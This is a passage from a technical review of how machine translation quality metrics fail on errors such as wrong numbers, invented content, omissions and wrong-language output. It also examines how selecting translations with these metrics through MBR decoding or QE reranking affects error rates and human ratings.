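In some ACES pairs the reference is ambiguous, so only the source shows which translation is correct. For example, "since" in an English reference can mean "because" or "from the time that", but the French or German source makes the meaning clear. MetricX-23 was right on all 106 pairs where the meaning was temporal and wrong on all 106 where it was causal. It evidently chose the temporal reading every time, regardless of the source.

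The results for gender are similar. For example, the German source has "die Bäckerin" (a female baker) and the English reference has "the baker", so the metric must use the source to rank "the female baker" above "the male baker". One MetricX-23 variant got 1 of 1,000 pairs right when the source described a woman in a stereotypically male occupation and 998 of 1,000 right when it described a man in one.

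Averaged over all these pairs, both metrics have a $\tau$ of about zero, as a coin toss would. But when a system is optimized against a metric, random preferences largely cancel out across sentences, while a fixed preference pushes the system the same way every time, so it can learn a simple rule ("always write *male*"). QE metrics mostly did better on this test, since they have only the source to compare the translation with. On the 2023 version, CometKiwi averaged 0.56 and COMET-22 averaged 0.05.

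### Numbers, names, dates and units

Published results on wrong numbers seem to contradict each other. In 2021 the organizers of WMT's metrics task took Chinese news texts with two human translations each, corrupted one translation, and checked whether metrics scored the corrupted version below the intact one, with the other human translation as the reference. When the corruption was a swapped number, COMET and BLEURT were both right in 99.7% of pairs, the QE version of COMET in 99.4%, and BLEU in 86%.

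In the ACES rerun, BLEURT scored 57% and COMET-22 scored 56% on the group that Amrhein and colleagues call "hallucination". Despite its name, this group consists mainly of word-level errors: wrong numbers, names, dates and units, and nonsense words.

Most of the disagreement probably comes from the design of the pairs. ACES has three levels of difficulty for numbers and names. In an invented example, the reference is "The bridge opened in 1936 and carries six lanes of traffic."

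| Level | Good translation | Incorrect translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The bridge opened in 1936 and has six traffic lanes. | The bridge opened in 1963 and has six traffic lanes. |
| 2 | The bridge opened in 1936 and has six traffic lanes. | The bridge opened in 1963 and carries six lanes of traffic. |
| 3 | Traffic has used the six-lane bridge since 1936. | The bridge opened in 1963 and carries six lanes of traffic. |

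The 2021 test corresponds to level 1. The two translations differ only in the number, so any penalty for the wrong number is enough to rank the good translation higher. At levels 2 and 3, the faulty translation is the reference with a changed number, and the good one is worded differently. The metric ranks them correctly only if the wrong number lowers the score more than the different wording does. In Amrhein and Sennrich's data, differences in wording affected the score three times as much as a wrong number, on average. A metric with this imbalance passes nearly every test at level 1 and fails many at level 3.

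The results fit this explanation. In both years, accuracy fell steeply from level 1 to level 3 for reference-based metrics and much less for QE metrics, which have no reference for the faulty translation to resemble. A related ACES set uses faulty translations that keep the words of the reference but swap their roles, for example by moving a 1932 event from Oslo to Zurich. Neural reference-based metrics averaged 52% on this set in both 2022 and 2023, while QE metrics averaged 61% in 2022 and 63% in 2023.

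The other large set, *DEMETR* (2022), follows the easier design. It covers translations from ten languages into English, with 35 kinds of edit and about 1,000 examples of each. Each edit changes only one thing in the translation. Edits are labeled by severity, with wrong numbers and changed negation rated as critical. Moghe and colleagues note that human annotators verified every example in *DEMETR* but not every example in ACES. So *DEMETR* is the cleaner test of whether a metric reacts to an error at all, while the harder levels of ACES test whether it reacts strongly enough.

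Candidates in real optimization usually differ in several ways at once, so they are more like the harder levels. The 2021 organizers also tested metrics on real German–English system outputs that handwritten rules had classified as right or wrong. On names and terminology, COMET ranked the right translation higher in 72% of pairs, and its QE version did so in only 58%.

For dates, ACES pairs a correct abbreviation ("Nov." for "November") with a wrong month. For units, it pairs a correct conversion with one that changes only the number or only the unit. If the reference has "100 feet", the correct translation has "30.5 metres" and the faulty one has "100 metres" or "30.5 feet". The faulty versions share more text with the reference than the correct one does, and Amrhein and colleagues considered this set too hard for the metrics of 2022. The published category averages don't separate dates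 and units from numbers and names, so there is less evidence on each.

Overall, metrics lower the score for wrong numbers and names, but by too little. The error itself doesn't usually raise the score, but a translation containing one can still score well if the metric favors the rest of its wording, as with a near-copy of the reference. The evidence is strong for metrics up to 2023, including several that researchers still use in 2026, such as CometKiwi and xCOMET-XL, but it doesn't cover MetricX-25. MetricX-23 ordered 83% of the word-level hallucination pairs correctly, which suggests some progress on these errors.

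### Negation and opposites

In the 2021 corruption test, replacing a word with its antonym was as easy to catch as changing a number, and BLEURT was right in 99.6% of pairs. ACES includes a harder version, in which the faulty translation is the reference with a noun replaced by its antonym, and the good translation is worded differently from the reference. BLEURT got 51% of the German–English pairs right in this version, an older COMET 58% and COMET-22 87%. The nouns were replaced automatically, so a few of the "antonyms" may not reverse the meaning.

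The most realistic test of negation, which is also the smallest, uses 177 English–German pairs of real system outputs that the WMT organizers collected in 2021. Professional translators had found that one output in each pair, but not the other, reversed a negation or switched a statement between positive and negative. The best metric was TER, an old formula that counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference, which was right on 132 pairs. BERTScore was right on 124, BLEURT on 119, COMET on 117 and COMET's QE version on 106, or 60%. Unlike the news text that metrics mostly train on, the sentences came from discussions among Wikipedia editors, and most contained toxic language.

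Metrics did better on negation in other tests. In the German–English set that used handwritten rules, COMET was right on about 85% of negation pairs, and a Chinese–English test at WMT in 2022 found that embedding-based metrics did relatively well on sentence-level negation. Metrics therefore seem to handle reversed meanings much as they handle wrong numbers. They usually penalize the error when nothing else differs, but in real outputs other differences outweigh it in somewhere between a seventh and two fifths of cases. That range comes from a few small test sets and from 2021 metrics. How well the metrics of 2025 and 2026 handle negation is unknown, because the WMT25 edge-case tests described below don't include it.

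### Invented content

To make addition errors, Amrhein and colleagues used a script that deletes a phrase from a source sentence and translates both versions. They then deleted the same phrase from the reference. The translation of the shortened source is the good one, and the translation of the full source is the bad one because it contains content missing from the shortened source and reference. In one example, the good translation has "the selection in Uptown Charlotte" and the bad one has "the selection of child-friendly options in Uptown Charlotte".

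Some neural metrics are surprisingly bad at detecting invented content. MetricX-23 and its QE version perform close to chance, and xCOMET-XXL scores the version with invented content higher in 56% of pairs. In 2022, an older QE version of COMET did so in 77%, which means it rewarded the error more often than it penalized it. CometKiwi and COMET-22 usually score the invented version lower.

Results were again different on an easier test, the 2021 corruption test, where COMET caught added words in 99.7% of pairs. An added word often makes the sentence less fluent, whereas the additions in ACES read naturally because they come from a translation of a complete sentence. The shortened source and reference in ACES may also be a little awkward, which would give the longer translation an advantage. The metrics may therefore be reacting to fluency in both tests. If so, fluent additions are more dangerous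 than awkward ones, because translation systems produce fluent text.

In the newest test, *MSLC25* (Knowles, Larkin and Lo, 2025) gave metrics from the 2025 competition a deliberately extreme case, with an empty source, an empty reference and a Chinese text as the translation, so that the whole output was invented. The forty texts were ten punctuation marks, ten words, ten phrases and ten full segments. The metric mr7.2.1, which prompts the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, gave all forty its lowest possible score. Another metric, rankedCOMET, a version of COMET, gave longer texts lower scores, as one would hope.

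Two reference-free metrics, Polycand-2 and UvA-MT, instead gave higher scores to longer invented translations. Polycand-2 also reads two alternative translations, and UvA-MT uses the probability that a language model assigns to the text. Some full segments scored near the middle of the range for real translations. Knowles and colleagues caution that the result may be specific to empty sources, but a metric that gives an average score to a translation of an empty source is still poor at detecting additions.

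There is good evidence that metrics miss invented content and that some reward it. Some 2025 metrics gave higher scores to longer invented content, which suggests that the problem persists, but this finding rests on forty items.

### Omission

Metrics are much better at detecting missing content than extra content. CometKiwi correctly ranked 96% of the omission pairs in ACES, and COMET-22 ranked 91% correctly. A script like the one used for the additions produced these pairs and left the original source and reference intact. Fluency doesn't help the faulty translation here, and comparing it with either text reveals the omission.

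One result from 2021 is an exception. When the organizers deleted a single word from a human translation, COMET scored the original higher in 99.7% of pairs. When they deleted a whole sentence from a segment of several sentences, COMET scored the original higher in only 47% of pairs and its QE version in 34%, compared with 95% for BLEURT and 99% for YiSi-1. There were only 88 such pairs, but the QE version of COMET clearly tended to score the translation with the missing sentence higher.

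A plausible explanation is that COMET averages over the tokens of each text. Deleting a word can leave a sentence visibly incomplete, which changes the vectors of the words around it. Deleting a whole sentence leaves fluent text, so the average may change little. YiSi-1 matches individual words of the reference to the output, so every word of the missing sentence lowers its score.

Most metrics catch an omitted phrase, with the larger xCOMET model a partial exception at 71%. Metrics may miss or even reward the omission of a whole sentence, though the evidence is one small test of older models. This would matter more for current translation systems than for those of 2021, because current systems often translate whole paragraphs.

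### Wrong language and copied sources

The wrong-language pairs in ACES are unusually hard. The faulty translation is a professional human translation into a related language, such as Catalan instead of Spanish, and the good one is a machine translation into the right language. Since QE metrics aren't given the target language, Amrhein and colleagues expected them to score the better-written human text higher. MetricX-23-QE did so in 85% of pairs. MetricX-23 and xCOMET-XXL did so in about 75%, even though both had a reference in the right language.

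When Zouhar and colleagues swapped Russian output for Ukrainian, they avoided this difference in quality, because one online service had produced both. They made the same kind of swap with Chinese, always from English sources. These are the average COMET-22 scores:

| Intended language | Correct output | Output in another language | Unrelated sentence | Empty line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian | 0.832 | Russian 0.807, Chinese 0.540 | 0.472 | 0.329 |
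| Russian | 0.853 | Ukrainian 0.797, Chinese 0.536 | 0.463 | 0.316 |
| Chinese | 0.862 | Russian 0.655, Ukrainian 0.644 | 0.435 | 0.391 |

Output in any wrong language lowers the score, but a related language lowers it very little. At $\beta=0.05$, the score difference between Ukrainian and Russian output multiplies the odds of the wrong language by 0.61, while the difference for Russian output instead of Chinese multiplies them by 0.016. Output in a completely different script still scores higher than a fluent sentence with the wrong meaning.

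The two tests are consistent. When two translations are equally good, COMET-22 slightly penalizes one that is in a related but wrong language. That penalty may be too small when the wrong-language translation is the better one, as in ACES. A system may well translate better into a large language than into a smaller related one, so speakers of smaller languages are most at risk.

Copying the source is a special case of output in the wrong language. Reference-based metrics penalize a copied sentence almost every time, because it differs from the reference. But the copy matches the source perfectly, which misleads QE metrics that compare meanings across languages. In 2022 several QE metrics almost always scored the copy above a real translation. One of them, KG-BERTScore, still had the highest ACES-Score that year. CometKiwi did well on copied sentences in 2022, and many QE metrics had improved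 by 2023, though none was close to perfect.

Knowles and colleagues tested the metrics of 2025 on 18 segments translated from Japanese into Chinese. Each segment had two candidate translations, one entirely in English and one that mixed English and Chinese. CometKiwi and UvA-MT each scored the English text higher in 17 of the 18 cases. MetricX-25 did so in 16, even though it had the Chinese reference. mr7.2.1 and Polycand-2 almost always preferred the mixed text. It isn't obvious how a metric should score mixed text, and the test didn't include a correct Chinese translation for comparison. Still, a metric that took account of the target language would be unlikely to rank a text with no Chinese above one that is partly Chinese.

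They also tried British and American spellings of the same 20 English sentences. Polycand-2 scored the American version higher for 16 of them, even when the target language was explicitly British English. The preference is harmless, but a system optimized against this metric could well drift towards American spelling.

The evidence of a blind spot is clearer for wrong-language output than for any other error here. QE metrics miss it because of how they are designed, and some metrics give it high scores when the text is good. In the 2025 tests, the scores of at least three metrics seem to depend little on the target language.

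### Empty output and nonsense

On average an empty line scores far below a real translation. For English–German the gap under COMET-22 is 0.5, which at $\beta=0.05$ would divide the odds of an empty output by about 23,000. CometKiwi leaves less of a gap when the target language is English. For German–English, Zouhar and colleagues report these averages:

| Output | CometKiwi score |
|---|---|
| Real translation | 0.794 |
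| Empty line | 0.537 |
| Fluent but unrelated English | 0.447 |
| The same English with shuffled words | 0.307 |

CometKiwi scores an empty line above a fluent but wrong translation. That may be reasonable, since an empty line misleads nobody, but it means an empty line can outscore a poor translation. Across eight language directions and 12,861 sentences, COMET-22 scored an empty line above the online service's translation 21 times, and CometKiwi did so 25 times. An empty line's score also varies with the source sentence.

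The 2025 metrics are inconsistent too. Given a real source and reference but an empty translation, MetricX-25 returned scores in the middle of its range. UvA-MT gave very low scores, as did mr7.2.1 in most cases, but mr7.2.1 scored some empty segments in the top half of its range. Since mr7.2.1 also gave its lowest score to every text without a source, a metric can penalize completely invented text without reliably penalizing empty translations.

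Knowles and colleagues also tested metrics on six checkpoints of a Japanese–Chinese system from different stages of training, with output ranging from unreadable and repetitive to passable. CometKiwi, MetricX-25 and UvA-MT all had some trouble ranking the worst checkpoints. UvA-MT scored the very worst one about as high as the good systems in the WMT competition, possibly because repetitive text is easy for a language model to predict. Knowles and colleagues point out that such a metric could misdirect a system's early training, when much of its output looks like this.

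Most metrics penalize empty output heavily on average but occasionally reward it on individual sentences. The evidence for this is solid for COMET-22 and CometKiwi, but for the 2025 metrics it consists of forty short tests in one language pair. In those tests, two of the five metrics gave some empty outputs middling or high scores.

### Whether metrics can locate the error

A metric may lower a translation's score because of something other than the planted error. To check whether metrics find the error itself, Moghe and colleagues marked its position in every ACES example and called the result SPAN-ACES. Scripts marked 34,514 examples by comparing the faulty translation with the good one or the reference, and human annotators marked the other 1,962. A metric that outputs error spans gets a span-F1 score, which combines precision (the share of its marks that are right) and recall (the share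 of errors it finds). The best score was 26.9 out of 100.

The low figure exaggerates the problem. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that SPAN-ACES labels only the planted error, so correctly marking another mistake in the same sentence counts as a false positive. If a metric marks the planted error and one other, its precision is 50% and its F1 is 67, even though both are real errors. The study therefore built a subset of 1,155 accuracy errors in 20 European languages, in which each faulty translation contains exactly one targeted problem.

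### Edits that metrics punish too hard

All the tests so far look for errors that metrics penalize too little. Huang and Baldwin (2023), in *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, looked for edits that metrics penalize too much. They started from 19,000 German–English system outputs from 2012, 2017 and 2022, and used four attack programs to search for small edits that lowered the BERTScore, BLEURT or COMET score by more than one standard deviation. The edited text had to remain about as fluent as before, as measured by the language model GPT-2.

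Such edits were easy to find. A program that replaces, inserts and merges words succeeded on about 99% of outputs against BERTScore and BLEURT, but on only one in five against COMET. Deleting words worked against COMET on about half of the outputs. Misspellings seldom lowered any metric's score enough to count as a success.

Human raters then scored a sample of the originals and the edited versions. In one example, changing "a large pot" to "a large casserole" lowered COMET's score by 2.4 standard deviations and the human rating by 0.95. Across three metrics, three years and four programs, the metric's score fell significantly further than the human rating in 25 of the 36 combinations. The problem was worst for good translations. On the 2022 outputs, the word-replacing and word-substituting programs reduced COMET's correlation with human ratings by more than 0.4.

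The search method explains part of this, because the programs kept only edits with a large effect on the metric. Even a metric with random errors in both directions would seem to penalize edits chosen this way too heavily. The study shows that metrics can penalize small edits too heavily and that such cases are easy to find, but not that metrics generally do so.

Huang and Baldwin also found that BERTScore gave inconsistent scores. For 160 of about 4,000 outputs, it rated the edited version as nearly the same as the original, but scored the edited version clearly lower against the reference. In one case, the only edit was inserting the word "good" into a sentence about Latin American music.

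An optimizer can gain little from overpenalization, because it favors high-scoring outputs and overpenalized ones score low. The edited versions are worse, so the metric pushes the system in the right direction, but too hard. In the formula from the previous section, a penalty 2.6 times too large raises the odds factor to the power of 2.6. If a fair penalty would halve the odds of "casserole", this one reduces them to about a sixth. Universal translations, fixed outputs that score highly for any source, are far more useful to an optimizer.

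Overpenalization can still do harm indirectly. If a metric penalizes a slightly odd word more than a wrong number, optimization will favor a translation with the wrong number over one with the odd word. The same happens when the metric penalizes a correct but unusual translation too heavily, as at the third level of ACES, which pairs a good paraphrase with a near-copy of the reference that has the wrong year.

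## What happens when a metric picks the best of many samples

Selection leaves the translation system unchanged, so it can be used to compare metrics directly. If selecting with one metric produces more wrong numbers than selecting with another from the same samples, the difference is due to the metric. The two usual selection methods are MBR decoding and QE reranking.

### How the two methods choose

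MBR decoding outputs the candidate with the highest average similarity to the stand-in references, which are usually the other samples. Suppose the system produces three sample translations of a source text that says a ferry leaves at 7:15. The similarities below are invented, and the averages exclude each sample's comparison with itself.

| Candidate | Similarity to A | Similarity to B | Similarity to C | Average |
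|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: The ferry leaves at 7:15. | – | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| B: Departure of the ferry is at 7:15. | 0.80 | – | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| C: The ferry departs at 7:50. | 0.90 | 0.84 | – | 0.87 |

C wins because its wording lies between that of A and B, even though A and B have the right time and C doesn't. If the metric took off another 0.06 whenever the times differed, the averages would be 0.82 for A, 0.79 for B and 0.81 for C, so A would win. This would lower C's average by 0.06, but it would also lower A's by 0.03, because the metric compares A with C as well as with B.

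This happens in any pool that contains errors. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the stand-in references has the right number, the rest all have the same wrong number, and each mismatch costs $\delta$. A correct candidate then loses $(1-q)\delta$ on average and a wrong one loses $q\delta$, so the correct candidate's advantage is

$$q\delta-(1-q)\delta=(2q-1)\,\delta.$$

If 90% of the samples have the right number and the rest share the same wrong one, 80% of the penalty for a wrong number remains. If 60% are right, only 20% remains, and below 50% the correct number becomes a disadvantage. If the wrong samples all have different wrong numbers, the correct number's advantage is $q\delta$, where $q$ is the share of samples that are right and $\delta$ is the full penalty, so it is never negative. COMET also compares each candidate with the source, which may preserve some of the penalty.

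MBR decoding therefore weakens the penalty for errors that many samples share. It penalizes outliers much more, since a sample unlike all the others gets a low average score. *MLLP-VRAIN UPV system for the IWSLT 2026 Simultaneous Speech Translation task* (2026) reports that MBR decoding, with 32 samples and chrF as the metric, performed about as well overall as greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, but produced fewer hallucinations and empty outputs. The developers left it out of their final system because of the extra computation it required.

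QE reranking uses a QE metric to score each candidate against the source alone, then outputs the one with the highest score. Because the metric doesn't compare candidates with each other, an error shared by many samples doesn't lower the score of a correct translation. But the metric also doesn't penalize an output for being unlike the other samples, so reranking can select a bizarre one that happens to score highly.

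### Wrong numbers and names in COMET's selections

Amrhein and Sennrich used MBR decoding to search for weaknesses in COMET that nobody had thought to test for. They trained one German–English and one English–German system on about 5.6 million sentence pairs. For each of roughly 1,000 news sentences per direction, COMET chose among 100 translations generated by ancestral sampling, in which the system draws each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns.

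Some of the selected translations had wrong numbers and names, even where most of the 100 samples had the right ones. One gave 1980 instead of 1970 as the year a musician left his band, and another misspelled the name of the Algerian president Tebboune as "Tebboene". MBR decoding got both right with chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts matching words.

To see how common this was, they used F1 scores to measure how well the numbers in each translation matched those in the source, and how well people's names matched those in the reference. Beam search, the standard decoding method at the time, keeps several partial translations as it looks for the most probable complete one.

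| Method | Numbers, German–English | Numbers, English–German | Names, German–English | Names, English–German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET, 2020 model (DA ratings) | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
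| MBR with COMET, 2021 model (MQM ratings) | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |

Even human translations score below 100 because the script counts "15:00" for "3 pm" as a mismatch, so Amrhein and Sennrich checked every mismatched number in the MBR output by hand. About 3% of all numbers were false alarms, regardless of which metric was used to choose the translations. Genuine errors made up 4.4% of numbers with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++ and 7.2% with the 2020 COMET model. With the 2021 COMET model, which was trained on more detailed human ratings, the error rate was 16.6%, almost four times the rate with BLEU.

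### Did COMET make number errors more common?

The study doesn't show whether selecting samples by metric raised or lowered the rate of wrong numbers, because Amrhein and Sennrich don't report the rate before selection. If it was 20%, even the 2021 COMET model lowered it. If it was 6%, BLEU and chrF++ lowered it and both COMET models raised it. Amrhein and Sennrich remark that most samples had the right number, but this covers only the examples they noticed and is consistent with either rate.

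Comparing MBR decoding with beam search doesn't isolate the effect of the metric. Beam search avoids improbable tokens, while ancestral sampling draws them regularly, so a pool of samples contains errors that beam search would seldom make. The lower scores for MBR with BLEU suggest that some of the difference between beam search and MBR decoding comes from sampling alone.

The comparison between metrics is sound, however, since all of them chose among samples from the same two systems. Selecting with COMET left more wrong numbers than selecting with BLEU or chrF++. This result agrees with the odds formula from the section on how missed errors spread, which predicts that errors with a smaller penalty survive selection more often, but it doesn't show that COMET rewards wrong numbers.

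Amrhein and Sennrich also had each metric pick the sample closest to two human translations, rather than the one closest to the other samples. The 2021 model's F1 for numbers rose by nine points in both translation directions, to 91.4 and 86.0, while the 2020 model's hardly changed. So the pool contained better translations, and much of the 2021 model's trouble with numbers seems to have come from comparing machine output with machine output.

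### Measuring the penalty for each kind of error

The earlier example of the odds formula used score drops for numbers, names and nouns. Those drops come from a test of the 2020 model, which COMET's developers recommended at the time. Amrhein and Sennrich again used the 100 samples as stand-in references, made the human reference a candidate and changed one word in it. They added, removed or replaced a single character, or swapped the whole word for another of the same kind.

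On average, changing a noun lowered the COMET score about six times as much as changing a number. Adding one stray letter to a noun lowered it by 0.255 in English and 0.160 in German, about four times as much as replacing an entire number (0.064 and 0.040). Replacing one digit in a German translation lowered it by 0.011, the smallest drop of any edit in the test.

BLEU had the opposite bias, penalizing changes to numbers and names more than changes to nouns. A noun often has several possible translations, and if the original noun doesn't occur in the stand-in references, changing it doesn't lower the score.

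The weakness with numbers isn't just a side effect of MBR decoding, where the samples may have been poor references. Amrhein and Sennrich repeated the test with two human translations as references and the beam search output as the candidate. The penalties grew to 0.068 for numbers, 0.123 for names and 0.360 for nouns. The penalty for numbers nearly doubled, as one would expect if errors in the samples had been diluting it, although the change of candidate may also have contributed. It was still less than a fifth of the penalty for nouns.

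### Retraining on planted errors

If COMET penalizes number errors too lightly because its training data contained few of them, adding examples should help. Amrhein and Sennrich took system outputs from that training data, corrupted a number or a name in each, and lowered the human rating by a fixed penalty. They added about 61,000 such examples to the 640,000 originals and retrained the 2020 model using a penalty of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 on the standardized rating scale.

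| Model | Drop for numbers | Drop for names | Drop for nouns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.037 | 0.068 | 0.232 |
| Penalty 0.2 | 0.047 | 0.069 | 0.219 |
| Penalty 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.198 | 0.279 |
| Penalty 0.8 | 0.393 | 0.343 | 0.337 |

By this test, the largest penalty solved most of the problem. The score drop for numbers was ten times as large as before, and the retrained model agreed with human ratings of whole systems as well as it had previously. But replacing a single digit still lowered the score less than replacing a letter in a noun. Swapping a whole name, an edit missing from the new training examples, also still lowered the score less than swapping a whole noun.

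The translations that the retrained model selected improved much less. F1 for numbers rose from 90.3 to 92.7 for German–English and from 89.1 to 90.2 for English–German. The human reference scored about 93 in both directions, so retraining closed most of the gap for German–English but only about a quarter of it for English–German. BLEU or chrF++ still did better on both numbers and names in both directions.

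The balance between the penalties was best when planted errors made up about 10% of the training data, and got worse above that. Amrhein and Sennrich suspect that XLM-RoBERTa, the pretrained model inside COMET, represents different numbers so similarly that later training can't easily separate them.

The repaired metric's penalty for planted errors was ten times as large, but its selections changed only modestly. Real samples differ in many ways at once, and the translation system's own number errors may not resemble those planted by a script. A developer who tested the repair only on planted errors would have overestimated its effect.

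### An early success in human ratings

A metric that lets through more number errors could still choose better translations overall, because number accuracy is only one part of quality. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, were the first to use neural metrics in MBR decoding, and they had professional translators rate the results. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence for German and English news.

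For English–German, the translators gave beam search an average MQM penalty of 2.03 per segment. MBR decoding with two versions of BLEURT lowered this to 1.57 and 1.66, while a human translation got 0.39. MBR with BLEU did slightly better than beam search, at 1.86, and MBR with YiSi did worse, at 2.45. For German–English, the best BLEURT version lowered the penalty from 0.35 to 0.27, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

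Accuracy improved along with style. In the English–German output, the major mistranslations marked by raters fell from 70 to 58, and major omissions fell from 18 to 7. The largest drop was in major errors for words unsuited to their context, from 151 to 98. Freitag and colleagues list only the categories with clear differences, and these don't count errors in numbers or names separately.

The success of MBR decoding depended on the translation system. When the experiment was repeated with a system a quarter of the size, MBR decoding raised the BLEURT score from 69.7 to 70.5, but the average rating translators gave the output fell from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale from 0 to 6. With the larger system, the rating had risen from 4.47 to 4.67. The BLEURT score rose in both cases, so a developer with only BLEURT scores couldn't have told that the smaller system's translations had become worse.

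Freitag and colleagues took candidates from one system and references from the other, and found that the small system's samples did more harm as candidates than as references. The BLEURT score was 76.2 when the large system supplied the candidates and the small one supplied the references, and 73.0 when the roles were reversed.

QE reranking did badly even with the large system. The translators rated beam search at 4.47 and the outputs selected by two QE versions of COMET at 4.05 and 3.44. Some of the selected translations had nothing to do with the source. The version whose selections were rated 3.44 rewarded errors, scoring those selections at 12.8, compared with 11.4 for a human translation and 10.9 for beam search.

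Freitag and colleagues blame the pool of samples, some of which were partly or wholly unrelated to the source. MBR decoding penalizes such samples because they differ from the rest, but QE reranking has no such safeguard.

### Later ratings found no general gain

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, repeated the comparison with a modern language model and more metrics. They sampled 128 translations per segment from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro using epsilon sampling, which excludes tokens below a small probability threshold. Professional raters then annotated translations of 400 segments under MQM in each of six language pairs: English into German, Hausa, Swahili, Hindi and Malayalam, and Chinese into English. The same rater scored all the competing translations of a segment, so differences between raters couldn't favour one method.

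No single metric generally improved on greedy decoding, whether used for MBR decoding or QE reranking. Four combinations of metric and language pair were significantly worse, including MetricX for Chinese–English and its QE version for English–Malayalam. Other neural metrics had still scored those translations above the greedy ones.

Chinese user reviews show the trade-off most clearly. The table gives average MQM penalties, where lower is better. The total includes other categories, such as style and terminology.

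| Method | Accuracy | Fluency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.23 | 0.51 | 2.28 |
| MBR with MetricX | 2.36 | 0.22 | 2.93 |
| QE reranking with MetricX-QE | 2.20 | 0.18 | 2.71 |
| MBR with xCOMET-XXL | 2.24 | 0.23 | 2.83 |
| MBR with COMET-22 | 1.75 | 0.32 | 2.45 |

Selecting with MetricX or xCOMET-XXL more than halved the fluency penalty but nearly doubled the accuracy penalty. More broadly, Kovacs and colleagues report that selecting with a single metric generally improved fluency in high-resource languages and worsened accuracy in most language pairs.

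The breakdown by text type supports the claim about accuracy better than the claim about fluency. It covers five metrics and seven text types in English–German and Chinese–English. Accuracy was worse than with greedy decoding in 27 of the 35 combinations of metric and text type, and five of the seven improvements came from a single type, English reviews translated into German. Fluency improved in well under half of the combinations. Many of these differences are small and each segment had only one rater, so the individual figures are uncertain.

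In one example, a customer describes phoning about a late order to ask whether it has shipped. The Chinese source continues, roughly, "Seller says not yet, can ship in the afternoon." Greedy decoding gave "The seller said not yet, and it will be shipped in the afternoon", and the rater took off one point for fluency. MetricX and xCOMET-XXL both chose a translation in which the sellers "don't have it in stock yet". This reads more naturally but invents a reason for the delay, and the rater took off ten points for accuracy.

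MetricX and xCOMET-XXL both rewarded this error. Using the human reference, MetricX scored the invented version 0.26 and the greedy one 0.66, where lower is better. xCOMET-XXL also scored the invented version better, but only by 1.000 to 0.999. COMET-22, MetricX-QE and a large version of CometKiwi all ranked the invented version below the greedy one.

The same example shows how noisy the ratings are. CometKiwi chose a translation saying that the order "was not ready yet", and the rater found no error in it. Another method chose one saying that it "is not yet ready", and the same rater took off five points for accuracy.

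### Why the two evaluations disagree

Kovacs and colleagues think the main reason is that translation systems have improved. In 2021, beam search output was often awkward or used the wrong word, so selecting translations with a metric that favoured natural wording could improve it a great deal. Gemini's greedy translations were already fluent, and raters preferred them overall to the human references in all six language pairs. Selection could therefore add little fluency, and the loss of accuracy outweighed that gain.

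They considered two other explanations. One was that some of the texts, such as speech transcripts and social media posts, were unlike the metrics' training data, but the results showed no clear pattern by type of text. The other was the choice of metrics, since BLEURT, which had done so well in 2021, wasn't among those they tested with raters. They doubt that it would have done much better, because its scores agreed with the raters about as well as MetricX's did on the translations that were rated. That check is imperfect, because other metrics had already selected those translations.

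They also point out that MetricX, as a reference-based metric, ignores the source. If many samples contain the same fluent hallucination, MBR decoding will favour it. This is the case where $q$ is below one half in the formula above. It can't fully explain the late order, since MetricX also scored the invented version higher with a human reference, and so did xCOMET-XXL, which uses the source.

Better systems are a plausible explanation, but neither study tested this directly by having the same metric choose among samples from an old and a new system. The small 2021 system also complicates the explanation, because it was the weakest of all and should have had the most to gain, yet selection made its translations worse. Perhaps selection helps only when the samples include good translations and the default output leaves room for improvement.

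### Choosing with several metrics at once

Combining metrics did give a clear improvement. Kovacs and colleagues had each metric rank the 128 samples and chose the sample with the best average rank, so a sample could no longer win because of one metric's weakness. Suppose one metric ranks a sample first and nine others rank it 60th. Its average rank is about 54, so it loses to a sample that all ten rank 20th.

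The best ensemble combined neural metrics, including MetricX, its QE version, COMET-22 and BLEURT, with word- and character-overlap scores such as BLEU and chrF. Raters found its translations significantly better overall than those from greedy decoding, and it came first in every language pair except English–Hindi. For the Chinese reviews, its total penalty was 2.06, against 2.28 for greedy decoding. Most of that gain was in fluency and style. Its accuracy penalty was 1.35, slightly above greedy decoding's but far below the 2.36 of MetricX alone.

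For the late order, the ensemble chose "The seller said not yet, it will be shipped in the afternoon." The rater took off two points for fluency, one more than for the greedy version, but none for accuracy. So the ensemble avoided the invented detail but did not choose the best translation in the pool.

Kovacs and colleagues' explanation is that different metrics give high scores to different bad translations, so averaging the metrics partly cancels out their errors. If so, averaging can't remove a weakness that most of the metrics share. Overlap scores may help with shared weaknesses, since they react to wrong numbers and wrong languages in ways that neural metrics often don't. The published results don't settle whether they help, because an ensemble without overlap scores had lower penalties in five of the seven types of text, but the one with them did better in each language pair as a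 whole.

### What changes with more samples

Drawing more samples gives a metric more good translations to choose from, but also more translations that it scores too highly. When the same metric selects and evaluates the translations, the benefit of more samples levels off. In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) generated 1,024 candidates per sentence from English into Spanish, Russian and German. With one translation model, about 60% of sentences reached at least 95% of their total gain by 128 candidates, while the others continued to improve.

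COMET-22 measured the gain and also chose the translations in MBR decoding. *Adding Chocolate to Mint* (2025) calls this overlap metric interference. The curve therefore shows how much selection can raise COMET's score, which may differ from how much it improves quality. The gain was largest for sentences where the translation model's next-word predictions were most uncertain. In MBR decoding, the rank correlation between this uncertainty and the gain ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 across models. Selection therefore has the most effect on difficult sentences, where the samples presumably also contain the most errors.

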